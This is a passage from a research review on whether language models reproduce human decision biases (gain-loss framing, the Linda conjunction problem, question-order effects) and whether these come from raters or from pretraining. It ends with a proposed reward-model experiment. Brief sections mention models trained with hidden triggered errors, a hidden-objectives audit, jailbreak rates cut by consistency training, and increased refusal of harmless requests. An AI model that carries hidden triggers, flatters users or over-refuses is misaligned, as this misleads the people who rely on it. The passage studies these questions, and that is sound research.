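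The base model followed the cue on 22% of the questions where a tuned model had followed it. Placing eight ordinary turns of conversation before the question raised that rate to 69%, with no further training. The same text without the user and assistant labels did not increase the cue's effect. The base model seems to have learned how to follow such cues in pretraining, and the chat setting activated that ability.

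The researchers traced much of this behavior to a few attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. In three of the five models they examined, resetting eight heads undid 69% to 92% of the switched answers across four kinds of cue. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it followed the cues, which suggests that tuning had not built the bias into those weights. However, the heads played only a modest role in free-form answers, and the experiments did not include gain-loss framing.

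This account fits the cross-tuning results. Pretraining can influence which biases appear after tuning, even if the base model shows little bias in a particular test. The account also allows for the possibility that later training affects bias. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was less affected by misleading cues than Tulu-3, which other developers built from the same base model.

A bias can also grow during a training stage in which raters have no direct role. Gupta and colleagues compared preference-trained models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that were checked and found correct. The effect of misleading cues grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a similar trend across the published stages of OLMo-3-7B. Its overall measure of bias was 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after preference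 training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with checked answers. What the paper calls deep bias stayed close to its pretrained level, and most of the later growth was in what it calls shallow bias. Because the overall measure also rose in the stage with checked answers, a rise during preference training does not by itself show that the model learned the bias from raters.

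## Whether language models err in the same pattern as people

If a model learned an error from people, whether from raters or from human writing, its error should resemble theirs in direction, size and the conditions under which it appears. The conditions are more useful evidence than direction or size, because a model is unlikely to reproduce by chance the circumstances in which a human error grows, fades or reverses. A match in direction alone could easily be chance, and training can change an effect's size.

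### Lives saved and lives lost

A model matches people on gain-loss framing if it chooses the sure option more often when the wording describes outcomes as gains rather than losses. Among people, the gain wording raised the share choosing the sure option by 50 percentage points in 1981 and by about half that in later replications. Prospect theory implies that the usual preferences can reverse when the gamble has only a small chance of success, because people give small probabilities too much weight. The framing effect disappeared among Mandel's participants who read both how many people would be saved and how many would not.

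Jones and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, giving a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 the disease problem with different population sizes and probabilities. At the original odds, GPT-3, like the students, chose the gamble far more often when the wording was about people not being saved. At higher odds, it consistently chose the gamble under both wordings.

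Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, because a gamble with high odds is closer to a sure thing. They did not test this, and prospect theory predicts otherwise when the sure option saves as many people as the gamble does on average. In that theory, people underweight high probabilities, so they should still prefer the sure gain. GPT-3 therefore erred in the same direction as people when the numbers were close to those in the famous problem, but probably not under the same range of conditions.

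The same paper applies the idea of framing to a quite different error. Jones and Steinhardt put an irrelevant function in front of programming problems and gave them to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the function's last line, and it copied that line into 81% of its answers on average. Codex was sensitive to something that should not matter, but the research on gains and losses does not predict that people would make this error.

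#### Six newer models

GPT-3 is several generations old. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested newer models on four scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario put 600 people, hectares or other units at risk. The sure option kept a third of them, and the gamble kept all or none. They wrote every scenario in both gain and loss wordings and randomized which option came first, so neither the topic nor the order of the options can explain the difference between wordings.

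In some runs, the model could pick up to four of seven information cards to read before deciding, each with a line about both options. The table shows how often each model chose the sure option without cards, and how much the gap between wordings shrank or grew when it could read up to four.

| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap without cards | Gap with four cards |
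|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 32 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 66 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 7 points |

All six models shifted in the same direction as people, most of them by more than people usually do. The researchers also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the sure option in 69% of decisions under the gain wording and 49% under the loss wording. This gap, 19 points before rounding, is a poor benchmark for the models because the students saw each topic in only one wording and always saw the gain scenarios first. But the students' 69% under the gain wording does suggest a difference from the models,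 since four of the six chose the sure option at least 97% of the time under that wording.

Gemini's gap fell from 27 points to 7 with cards, but the loss wording lowered its log-odds of choosing the sure option by an estimated 2.1 both with and without cards, close to the 2.2 for the students of 1981. By that measure, Gemini was as sensitive to wording with cards as without them, and the gap shrank because its choices were closer to unanimous.

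One card describes what each option would keep and another what it would lose, so a model that opens both sees the outcomes in both wordings, much as Mandel's human participants did. For GPT-4.1 the gap almost vanished. For GPT-4o-mini it fell to 36 points with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. The students who opened four cards had a gap of only 6 points, though they had chosen how much to read.

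The reason the gap usually shrank is unclear. Most cards listed reasons against the gamble, so they may have pushed models toward the sure option without making them less sensitive to wording. The models also answered in two steps with cards but in one step without them, and this change of format may account for part of the drop.

Two other results suggest that the models were reacting to particular sentences. With cards available, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described as "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, but both chose it in at least 96.7% of runs for every other scenario. Chandramouli and Gernand note that the models may have recognized the textbook problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points between the original scenarios and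 two paraphrases, depending on the model, so testing only one wording could give a badly wrong estimate of the effect's size.

### When a loss wording makes models more cautious

Loss wording doesn't always make people take more risks. When it describes a single action by its chance of failure, as when a doctor quotes an operation's death rate, people tend to like the action less.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tested seven models for framing effects, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts covered 240 decisions about things like medical treatment and investments. One version of a prompt might give an 80% chance of success, and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

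The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but reversed it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". So at least 92% of the changes were toward caution, which is also the direction people shift with this kind of framing. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-5 and 22% to 33% for the other five models.

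The effect also depended on the odds. The models rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5, and the loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. If people's ratings changed with the odds in the same way, that would be good evidence of a shared pattern. The researchers had people rate the tone of the models' answers, but did not collect people's own advice on the same decisions.

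*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models in a range of scenarios and found that the amount of risk they accepted depended on the kind of gain or loss at stake. It attributes this to human habits of judgement embedded in language, and cites Mandel's work on how context changes the way people interpret numbers. If that explanation is right, the models' errors would come from people, but through pretraining text rather than raters.

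### Judging the tone of a sentence

A fair comparison needs people and models to answer the same questions. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) made such a comparison in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*. For their dataset, WildFrame, they collected 1,000 real texts with a clear positive or negative sentiment and reframed each one in a more positive or more negative light. People and eleven language models then judged the sentiment of the reframed texts.

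Every model's response to the reframing correlated with people's, at 0.52 or higher. OpenAI's GPT models had the lowest correlations. A correlation of 0.52 means that one set of responses accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the other. Positive reframing affected both people and models more than negative reframing did.

However, WildFrame measures sentiment, not choice. A sentence's sentiment depends partly on its wording, so an accurate judge should answer differently when the wording becomes more cheerful, and neither the people nor the models were making a mistake by doing so. The results show that models judge tone somewhat as people do, which may be a precondition for a human framing effect, but they don't show that a model would recommend a different program when the tone changes.

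### Winning money and losing it

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares the risky choices of 20 models with those of 360 people. It reports that gain-loss framing affects conversational models but not reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems. But the experiment changed the outcomes as well as the wording. In one pair of gambles, the choice was between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 3,500. In the loss version, the same amounts were losses.

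Their measure of consistency also has an unexpected property. Let g be the share of choices that go to the gamble when the amounts are wins, and l the share when they are losses. The score for a pair of gambles is

1 − |g − (1 − l)|

Someone who always maximizes the average payoff takes the gamble when the choice is between wins, because the gamble is worth 4,000 on average, and takes the sure loss. This gives g = 1 and l = 0, so the score is 1. Someone who behaves exactly as prospect theory describes does the reverse (g = 0, l = 1) and also scores 1. Someone who always takes the sure option scores 0. A high score therefore shows that preferences flip when wins become losses, but not in which direction. This may help explain why people scored as less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, which surprised Ge and colleagues.

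Across all versions of the questions, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of a payoff maximizer. Three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the maximizer. The conversational models resembled people slightly more, but the closest of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's choices.

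Models and people also reacted differently when Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities in some questions with a list of past payoffs. The change made people behave more like payoff maximizers and the leading models less so. If the models had learned the human pattern, they should have shifted in the same direction as people.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. When the question stated the probabilities, people and GPT-4.1 shared an unusual pattern of choosing decisively among wins and almost at random among losses. But the fitted values implied that people gave small probabilities too much weight, while GPT-4.1 gave them too little. These comparisons rest on three pairs of gambles, so a different set could give different results.

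### Linda under another name

In the conjunction fallacy, a model errs in the same direction as people if it judges the longer description more likely. Comparing the size of the error fairly requires giving people and models the same format. The most informative test varies whether the added detail fits the character sketch. People who judge by resemblance should make the error when the sketch suggests a feminist and the added detail is that she is one, but much less often when the added detail is as unexpected as the occupation.

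The original problem is a poor test because it appears in many textbooks and articles along with its answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* shows how much this can matter by testing the decision model Jev on an original and an edited version of the task. In both, Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original version and wrongly in all 500 responses to the edited one.

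On the edited task, Jev made the same error as people but more often, since only 85% of students made it even on the famous version. Jev's dependence on familiar wording is harder to interpret, because someone who had learned about Linda in a psychology course might also answer the original correctly and then fail on a disguised version. To find out whether Jev judges by resemblance, a researcher would have to vary how well the extra detail fits the sketch. If Jev chose the longer description even when the detail did not fit, it might just favor longer or more specific answers.

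Researchers call this dependence on particular words token bias, because a model's answer follows the familiar tokens in a problem instead of its logic. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found it in a broader test of probability problems. Eight models averaged 96% accuracy on standard exercises but 59% on counterintuitive ones designed to trigger hasty reasoning. Performance dropped by more than 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems. The test covers more than conjunctions, so it can't show how often these models would commit the Linda error, but it suggests that their success on famous problems overstates their grasp of probability.

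Another approach keeps the familiar wording but changes the correct answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds a sentence to Linda's description saying that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The second option is now correct because the description states it. A model that recites the solution to the original problem would choose "bank teller" and might explain that people often fall for the conjunction fallacy. The paper includes a response by OpenAI's o1 to this problem among its examples of answers corrupted by the familiar puzzle.

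This altered problem helps distinguish judgment by resemblance from recall of memorized material, either of which could explain an error on the original. A person who judges by resemblance should get the altered version right, because Linda resembles a feminist and the text says she is one. An error here would therefore point to memorized material rather than a human bias.

#### Random errors and systematic ones

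Random variation can produce conjunction errors too. Suppose a model's estimates for "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" vary independently and by the same amount around the correct probabilities. "Feminist bank teller" can't be the more probable of the two, so the model should rate it higher at most half the time. An error rate of 85% therefore requires a systematic cause, while a rate of 30% might not.

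A more detailed comparison uses several related probabilities. One way to model human judgement is to suppose that a person recalls examples and misreads each one with probability d. If the correct probability is p, her average estimate is

(1 − 2d)p + d

This pulls low estimates up and high ones down. Take two events with P(A) = 30%, P(B) = 50% and P(A and B) = 20%, which makes P(A or B) = 60%. If d is 10%, her average estimates are 34%, 50%, 26% and 58%. They still obey the rule

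P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

because both sides come to 84%. But they break the rule that P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). The correct value of the last term is 10%, and her average estimate of it is 18%, so the two parts add up to 44% instead of 34%. The excess is exactly d, whatever the events are.

If a model had learned to judge like this person, its estimates would satisfy the first rule on average and violate the second by the same amount each time. This pattern is much more specific than general inconsistency. A researcher could test for it using events that appear in no textbook, if she also collected people's estimates for the same events.

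### A numerical rule in answers to polls

Order effects allow an unusually exact test. Their direction varies from question to question, but Wang, Solloway, Shiffrin and Busemeyer reported in 2014 that people's answers to many pairs of questions follow a numerical rule called the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). Kang (2026) explains the rule and applies it to a language model in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*.

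The rule concerns people who say yes to one question and no to the other. It states that their share is the same in both orders:

P(answers differ, A first) = P(answers differ, B first)

The share of people who give different answers to the two questions equals the share who say yes to A plus the share who say yes to B, minus twice the share who say yes to both. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore when Clinton came first. If 44% said yes for both, then 50 + 60 − 88 = 22% gave different answers. When Gore came first, 68% said yes for Gore and 57% for Clinton. For the rule to hold, the share saying yes for both would have to rise to 51.5%, since 68 + 57 − 103 = 22.

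In the actual poll, 22.1% of respondents gave different answers to the two questions in one order, and 22.5% did in the other. Wang and colleagues found similar approximate agreement in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. Probability theory doesn't require this agreement, because different people answer the questions in each order. The quantum model of question order, described earlier, predicts it without any adjustable parameters.

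#### Why passing the test isn't enough

A much simpler process also satisfies the rule. Suppose a respondent answers the second question by repeating her first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers as if she had heard only the second question. If a and b are the shares who say yes when each question comes first, the probability that her two answers differ is

(1 − r) · [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

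Exchanging a and b leaves this unchanged, so the QQ equality holds exactly. With r = 40%, the process reproduces the shifts in the poll, predicting 61% for Gore in second place and 57% for Clinton. But it predicts that 30% of people would give different answers, compared with about 22% in reality.

If simple repetition caused the order effect, the effect should also be larger the more the two questions' ratings differ when each is asked first. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship in people (correlation 0.04). A model that copied the human pattern should therefore satisfy the equality without showing this relationship.

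#### A test on one small model

Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three were copies of historical pairs with the names changed, and five were new. For each pair, Kang recorded the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers to the first question. He then put each answer into the conversation in turn, asked the second question, and recorded the probabilities again. He combined these figures to get the probability of each pair of answers, then repeated the procedure with the questions in the opposite order.

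The model broke the rule on 13 of the 18 pairs, counting a difference of more than 2 percentage points between the two orders as a break. It broke the rule on six of the ten historical pairs, and on one of those the difference was 98 points. People's answers come close to satisfying the rule, so the model did not reproduce the human pattern in this test.

The failure may reflect the measurement more than the model's opinions. On 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the probabilities were above 99% or below 1%. If a respondent always gives the same answer to a question in a given order, the gap between the two orders can only be 0 or 100 points. Kang's method treats one model's probabilities as if they described a survey population, whose members disagree with one another. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent in a given year did not help much, as its answers on seven of eight pairs remained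 almost fixed.

One pair of questions shows that a pass can be misleading. With question A first, the model answered yes to both questions 38.7% of the time and no to both otherwise. With question B first, it always answered no to both. The order changed the rate of yes answers to each question by about 39 percentage points, but the equality still held because the two answers always matched.

Kang found no earlier study that used a conversation like this one to test the QQ equality on language models. One model with 4 billion parameters can't represent the leading models of 2026, which may give more varied or more stable answers. Whether those models follow this part of the human pattern is still unknown.

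### Preferring an option for its position

A model can also favor an answer because of its position or the letter that labels it, which is easy to mistake for one of the human effects. Suppose a model picks the first option 90% of the time, whatever the options say. On the Linda problem, it would seem to commit the fallacy 90% of the time if the longer description came first and 10% of the time if it came second. If the researcher used both orders equally often, the overall rate would be 50%, and the researcher could see that position was responsible. People's choices on the Linda problem did not depend on the order of the two statements.

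Jev mildly favored whichever answer came first. On the original conjunction task, it gave the correct answer a probability of 93.6% when that answer came first and 86.5% when it came second. The order never changed its choice. Ge and colleagues found that the order of two gambles strongly influenced the conversational models and hardly affected the reasoning models.

Labels affected Kang's results as well. For 13 of the pairs, the model answered with the letter A or B, and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping the letters the second time. On four pairs, the swap changed whether the model satisfied the QQ equality. On another, from 1997, the difference between the two question orders was −56 points with one labeling and +92 with the other. Averaging the two would have given 18 points and hidden two large effects in opposite directions.

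People's survey answers can also depend on the order of the choices. Kang cites a study in which Rupprecht and colleagues gave 18 models questions from the World Values Survey and found that almost all favored the last answer offered. To tell whether such a preference came from people, a researcher would need to know which position people favor on the same questions in the same format. An effect that reverses when the letters A and B are swapped is unlikely to reflect anyone's opinion on the questions.

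## Whether the test still works on capable models, and how to run it

A model could follow raters' approval closely and still answer the disease problem the same way under both wordings. It may recognize the problem from a textbook or work out that the two wordings are equivalent. Raters may have rewarded answers that look consistent, or developers may have trained the model to ignore changes in wording. In any of these cases, the model could show no framing effect and still side with raters on questions they get wrong for other reasons.

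### Familiar problems and new ones

Newer language models already make some human-like errors less often. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tested OpenAI's models on 200 questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. One question asks for the price of a rice cooker when it and a food processor cost $200 together and the food processor costs $40 more. The tempting answer is $160, but the correct answer is $80. The last version of GPT-3 before ChatGPT answered 10.5% of the questions correctly, ChatGPT 79.5%, and GPT-4 97%.

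Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis had written new versions of the classic questions, so the models could not have remembered the answers. Much smaller models also did badly, but about 81% of their answers were neither correct nor the tempting mistake. The human-like errors appeared as models became more capable, then mostly disappeared as they improved further. If framing effects follow the same course, a test for them may work only on moderately capable models. However, each of these questions has a correct answer that a model can calculate, while the disease problem does not.

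The conjunction fallacy seems to depend more on familiarity. The decision model Jev solved a well-known conjunction problem but failed an edited version of it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* also tested Jev on 30 new scenarios that differed in topic, wording, language and the plausibility of the added detail. Jev chose the less probable statement in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. In the same experiments, it answered three adapted verbal puzzles correctly in all 1,500 responses, so rewriting a problem does not always bring an error back.

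A researcher worried that a model is repeating textbook answers can write new problems with the same structure but different stories, numbers and phrasing, and keep them unpublished until the test is over. This rules out recognition as an explanation for correct answers. New problems don't help if the model has learned to reason correctly about this kind of problem, because it will get them right too.

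### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Reasoning could remove a framing effect. If a model writes out that saving 200 of 600 people means 400 will die, both wordings appear before its final answer, whichever one the user chose. An approval predictor can do this as easily as a goodness tracker.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes models less sensitive to wording. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested models on comparing quantities, using prompts that contained cues such as "more" or "less". When models reasoned freely before answering, their rates of error in the direction of the cue mostly fell below 30%. The cues still had some effect, and reasoning inside a fixed answer format helped less. Models often solved the problem correctly but then used the cue word in their answer. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing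 better than less capable models of similar size, but were not comparably better at resisting other biases.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested more directly whether additional reasoning reduces bias. Kraishan gave seven models 30 management decisions covering six biases and varied how much the models could reason before answering. Bias was measured as how far the biasing feature shifted a model's answer, as a fraction of the answer scale. Ignoring direction, the shift was 0.031 larger in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. No model's shifts became reliably smaller as it reasoned more.

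The range of reasoning lengths was limited. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whichever limit Kraishan requested, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any problem. The results therefore can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

On Kraishan's framing problems, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction to people, by an average of a third of the scale. Kraishan points out that this is compatible with earlier reports of resistance to framing, because a reversed shift would count as resistance in a test that measures only the human error. The reversal is harder to reconcile with Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, in which six models shifted in the human direction. It might come from Kraishan's problems or their scoring, since there were only five problems and the human direction was taken from an existing benchmark instead of from people answering the same questions.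 If the reversal is real, it fits neither approval prediction nor goodness tracking.

Reasoning can strengthen a model's preference for options in a particular position. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking four small models to explain their reasoning raised the estimated position bias in three of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In the fourth model, Qwen 3 8B, the bias changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14.

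Adding an emotional story is another change of presentation that should not affect a decision based on fixed rules. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found no significant effect of such stories on the decisions of o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1. But the 95% confidence intervals include shifts of about 10 percentage points in either direction, as large as many human framing effects.

These experiments suggest that reasoning helps most when a model can work out a correct answer. The disease problem is a mixed case, because a model can work out that the wordings are equivalent but not which program to choose. An examiner should test the same model with and without reasoning. If the effect appears only without reasoning, the model has learned the human pattern but can override it.

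### Instructions to avoid bias

A developer or user can also tell a model to avoid bias, without training it further. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to think carefully and rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the one the same model gave without the biasing feature. The table shows average accuracy for the framing effect and for the five biases where the instruction lowered accuracy most.

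| Bias | Tendency in people | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Choices change with the wording | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Immediate rewards count for too much | 42.8% | 21.8% |
| Disposition effect | Investors sell winners and keep losers | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Mental accounting | Money's source or purpose affects its use | 33.4% | 16.8% |
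| Halo effect | One good quality improves the judgement of others | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| Negativity bias | Bad information counts for too much | 30.8% | 19.2% |

The instruction helped only a little with framing, and three-quarters of the models' answers still differed from those they gave without the biasing feature. The losses on the other biases are harder to interpret because, in Huang and colleagues' examples, the instruction accompanies only the prompt with the biasing feature. If the instruction itself makes a model more cautious, its answers could move away from the comparison answers even as the bias shrinks. Adding the instruction to both prompts would separate this effect from a real increase in bias.

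Even a small improvement matters for the signature test, because many deployed chatbots receive hidden instructions from their developers. These could weaken a framing effect without changing what the model learned from raters. An examiner should therefore run the test without hidden instructions where possible, or at least keep them the same under both wordings.

### Rewarding and training consistency

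Raters who see only one wording of a problem can't check a model's consistency, but they can see whether a response mentions both the survivors and the deaths. If they prefer responses that do, training will teach the model to restate problems in both wordings, which may remove the framing effect from its recommendations.

It is unclear whether raters reward such restatements, but reward models do favor other visible signs of careful work. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models, including language models acting as judges, chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. It links these preferences to patterns in the training data of widely used reward models. A table listing lives saved and lives lost might therefore win approval partly for its layout.

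Developers can also train for consistency directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, wanted models to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's remark that they like a particular wrong answer. One of their methods has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without the cue and save its answer.
2. Add the cue to the question.
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the question with the cue.

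A second method trains the model's internal activations to be similar with and without the cue. With this training, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, avoided the user's wrong answer 64% of the time, up from 49%. The first method also made Gemini 2.5 Flash harder to trick into answering dangerous requests. On one test, such tricks succeeded 2.9% of the time, down from 67.8%, though the model also refused more harmless requests.

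Neither method requires correct answers. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, and they prevented this by using only prompts the model already handled well without the cue. The same risk applies to approval. Suppose a model has copied the students of 1981 and recommends the sure program 72% of the time in the gain wording and 22% in the loss wording. If a developer trains it to answer the loss wording as it answers the gain wording, it will recommend the sure program 72% of the time in both and pass the framing test. But 72% is still the rate at which people preferred the sure program when they read about lives saved.

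Other methods work on the reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, make superficial changes to the response that raters preferred, such as removing formatting, and measure how far its lead over the rejected response moves. They give each comparison the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the ranking reverses. If the lead moves by 0.4 points on average and never reverses, the comparison gets a weight of 0.6. On the hardest part of a standard test, this raised the accuracy of a reward model with 4 billion parameters from 41.3% to 50%.

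DynaCF would probably not change the framing effect in the disease problem, because it changes only the preferred response and keeps the prompt fixed, as Wu and colleagues' main paraphrase penalty did. A developer who applied the same idea to prompts could remove the effect, so examiners need to know what consistency training a model has had before they interpret a pass.

If the effect is absent for any of these reasons, its absence is weak evidence about approval prediction. A better test must therefore use an error that a capable model has no other reason to make or avoid.

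### Errors planted by researchers

A researcher can invent such an error and teach it to a model. Pretraining text would not contain the error or explain how to avoid it, so if the model later makes it, the researcher knows it came from the teaching.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to make particular mistakes when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, so a model asked whether 27 + 31 = 68 should answer "true" for Bob and "false" for Alice.

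Mallen and colleagues then trained simple probes on the models' activations, using only questions with Alice's name. On questions with Bob's name, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those it was trained on. The activations still contained much of the information needed to answer correctly, so a planted error in a model's answers doesn't show that the model lacks the right answer. The same could be true of a framing error.

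These models learned Bob's mistakes from answers labeled as correct, not from raters' comparisons. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) comes closer to preference training. It introduced a bias toward a certain format or longer answers into a chosen share of the training comparisons, then tested the models on data with the opposite bias. When all the training comparisons contained the bias, every model matched more than 99% of them.

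Format and length are poor choices for separating the influence of raters from that of pretraining, because a base model may already favor some formats. A 2025 exercise, in which researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objectives, used more arbitrary biases. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model's developers trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, including that they rate recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and Spanish answers higher for containing a color word. A model is unlikely to have learned either of these beliefs from human writing.

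A planted bias is most useful if it appears in problems unlike those used in training. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) offers some reason to expect that it will. The paper tested how a user's stated liking or dislike for a text affects a model's evaluation of it, with training on poems and mathematical solutions. The effect appeared in all three models, including when they evaluated arguments, which were not part of the training.

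### A design that separates the explanations

An experiment could combine a planted bias with real raters' framing effects. It would start from one base model, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models with different bases can differ even after identical preference training. Christian and colleagues have published their training code and reward models, which would provide a starting point. The experiment would have five steps:

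1. Write new problems like the disease problem, each with a gain wording and a loss wording. Mention in each prompt that the details come from a blue folder or a green folder, chosen at random.
2. Prepare two responses to each problem, one recommending the sure option and the other the gamble. Neither should repeat the outcomes, so that the same two texts fit both wordings.
3. Show each rater only one wording of a problem, chosen at random, and record which response she prefers.
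4. Train reward models on four versions of the labels, as described below.
5. Test the reward models on new problems, then use them to train language models and test those with and without reasoning.

If the raters' choices don't change with the wording, the experiment can stop after the third step. If they do change, the four versions of the labels are:

- **Real.** Each choice stays with the wording the rater saw.
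- **Shuffled.** The researchers reassign the two wordings at random among the choices for each problem. The raters' overall preferences stay the same, but they no longer depend on the wording.
- **Reversed.** The researchers attach each choice to the wording the rater did not see, which creates a framing effect in the opposite direction.
- **Planted.** The researchers start with the shuffled labels and change enough of them to favor the sure option when the folder is blue. They make this effect as large as the raters' real framing effect.

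The folder's color doesn't affect which option is better. The base model may already have associations with blue or green, so half of the training runs in the planted condition should favor the sure option for green folders instead.

The table shows what the simplest version of each position predicts. The predictions for the view that a framing effect proves little assume that the effect comes from pretraining.

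| Labels | Effects are inherited | Training filters them out | Their presence proves little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Shift in the human direction | Little or no shift | Shift in the human direction |
| Shuffled | No framing shift | Little or no shift | Shift in the human direction |
| Reversed | Shift against the human direction | Little or no shift | Shift in the human direction |
| Planted | Shift with the folder's color only | Little or no shift with color | Human framing shift, with or without a color shift |

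Training on real labels alone can't distinguish the first position from the third, and testing finished chatbots has the same problem. Also training on shuffled and reversed labels distinguishes them, because only the labels change while the problems, responses and base model stay the same.

A mixture of sources is more likely than any pure case. Let a be the pretrained model's contribution to the framing effect and b the labels' contribution, both measured as changes in the sure option's lead in score. If the two simply add up, the reward models should show these shifts:

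- a + b with real labels
- a with shuffled labels
- a − b with reversed labels

Suppose the measured shifts are 1.5, 0.6 and −0.3. Half the difference between the first and last gives b = 0.9, and their average gives a = 0.6. The shift measured with shuffled labels is also 0.6, which supports the assumption that the contributions add. The raters then account for 0.9 of the 1.5 shift in the ordinary reward model, or 60%.

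If the raters' framing effect and the planted color effect are equally strong in the labels, but the reward model learns more of the framing effect, familiarity with human errors probably made the framing effect easier to learn. This would support Christiano's suggestion that a model can reuse its ability to predict people. It would also mean that experiments in which a large model learns from a small model's mistakes understate how readily models copy human mistakes.

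Training a reward model only on these problems would strongly push it to pick up on the wording. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with the problems making up about 10% and then 1% of an ordinary set of comparisons. They could also add a condition in which both responses restate the outcomes as lives saved and lives lost. If the filtering position is right, the raters' own framing effect would shrink in that condition, before any model learned from their choices.

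The design identifies where a framing effect came from, but not whether the effect predicts other kinds of approval prediction. To test that, researchers could train varied reward models on the same raters' labels, including labels for questions on which those raters are confidently wrong for reasons unrelated to wording. If the models with larger framing effects also copied more of the other mistakes, the framing effect would be a useful warning sign. Otherwise it would show only that a model had learned one particular error.

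### How many problems the test needs

Suppose a model chooses the sure option in 60% of problems under the gain wording and 50% under the loss wording. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of problems needed for each wording is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

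where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For 60% and 50%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 problems per wording. The number depends strongly on the size of the effect.

| Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Problems needed per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 22% | 12 |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 59 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 50% | 1,562 |

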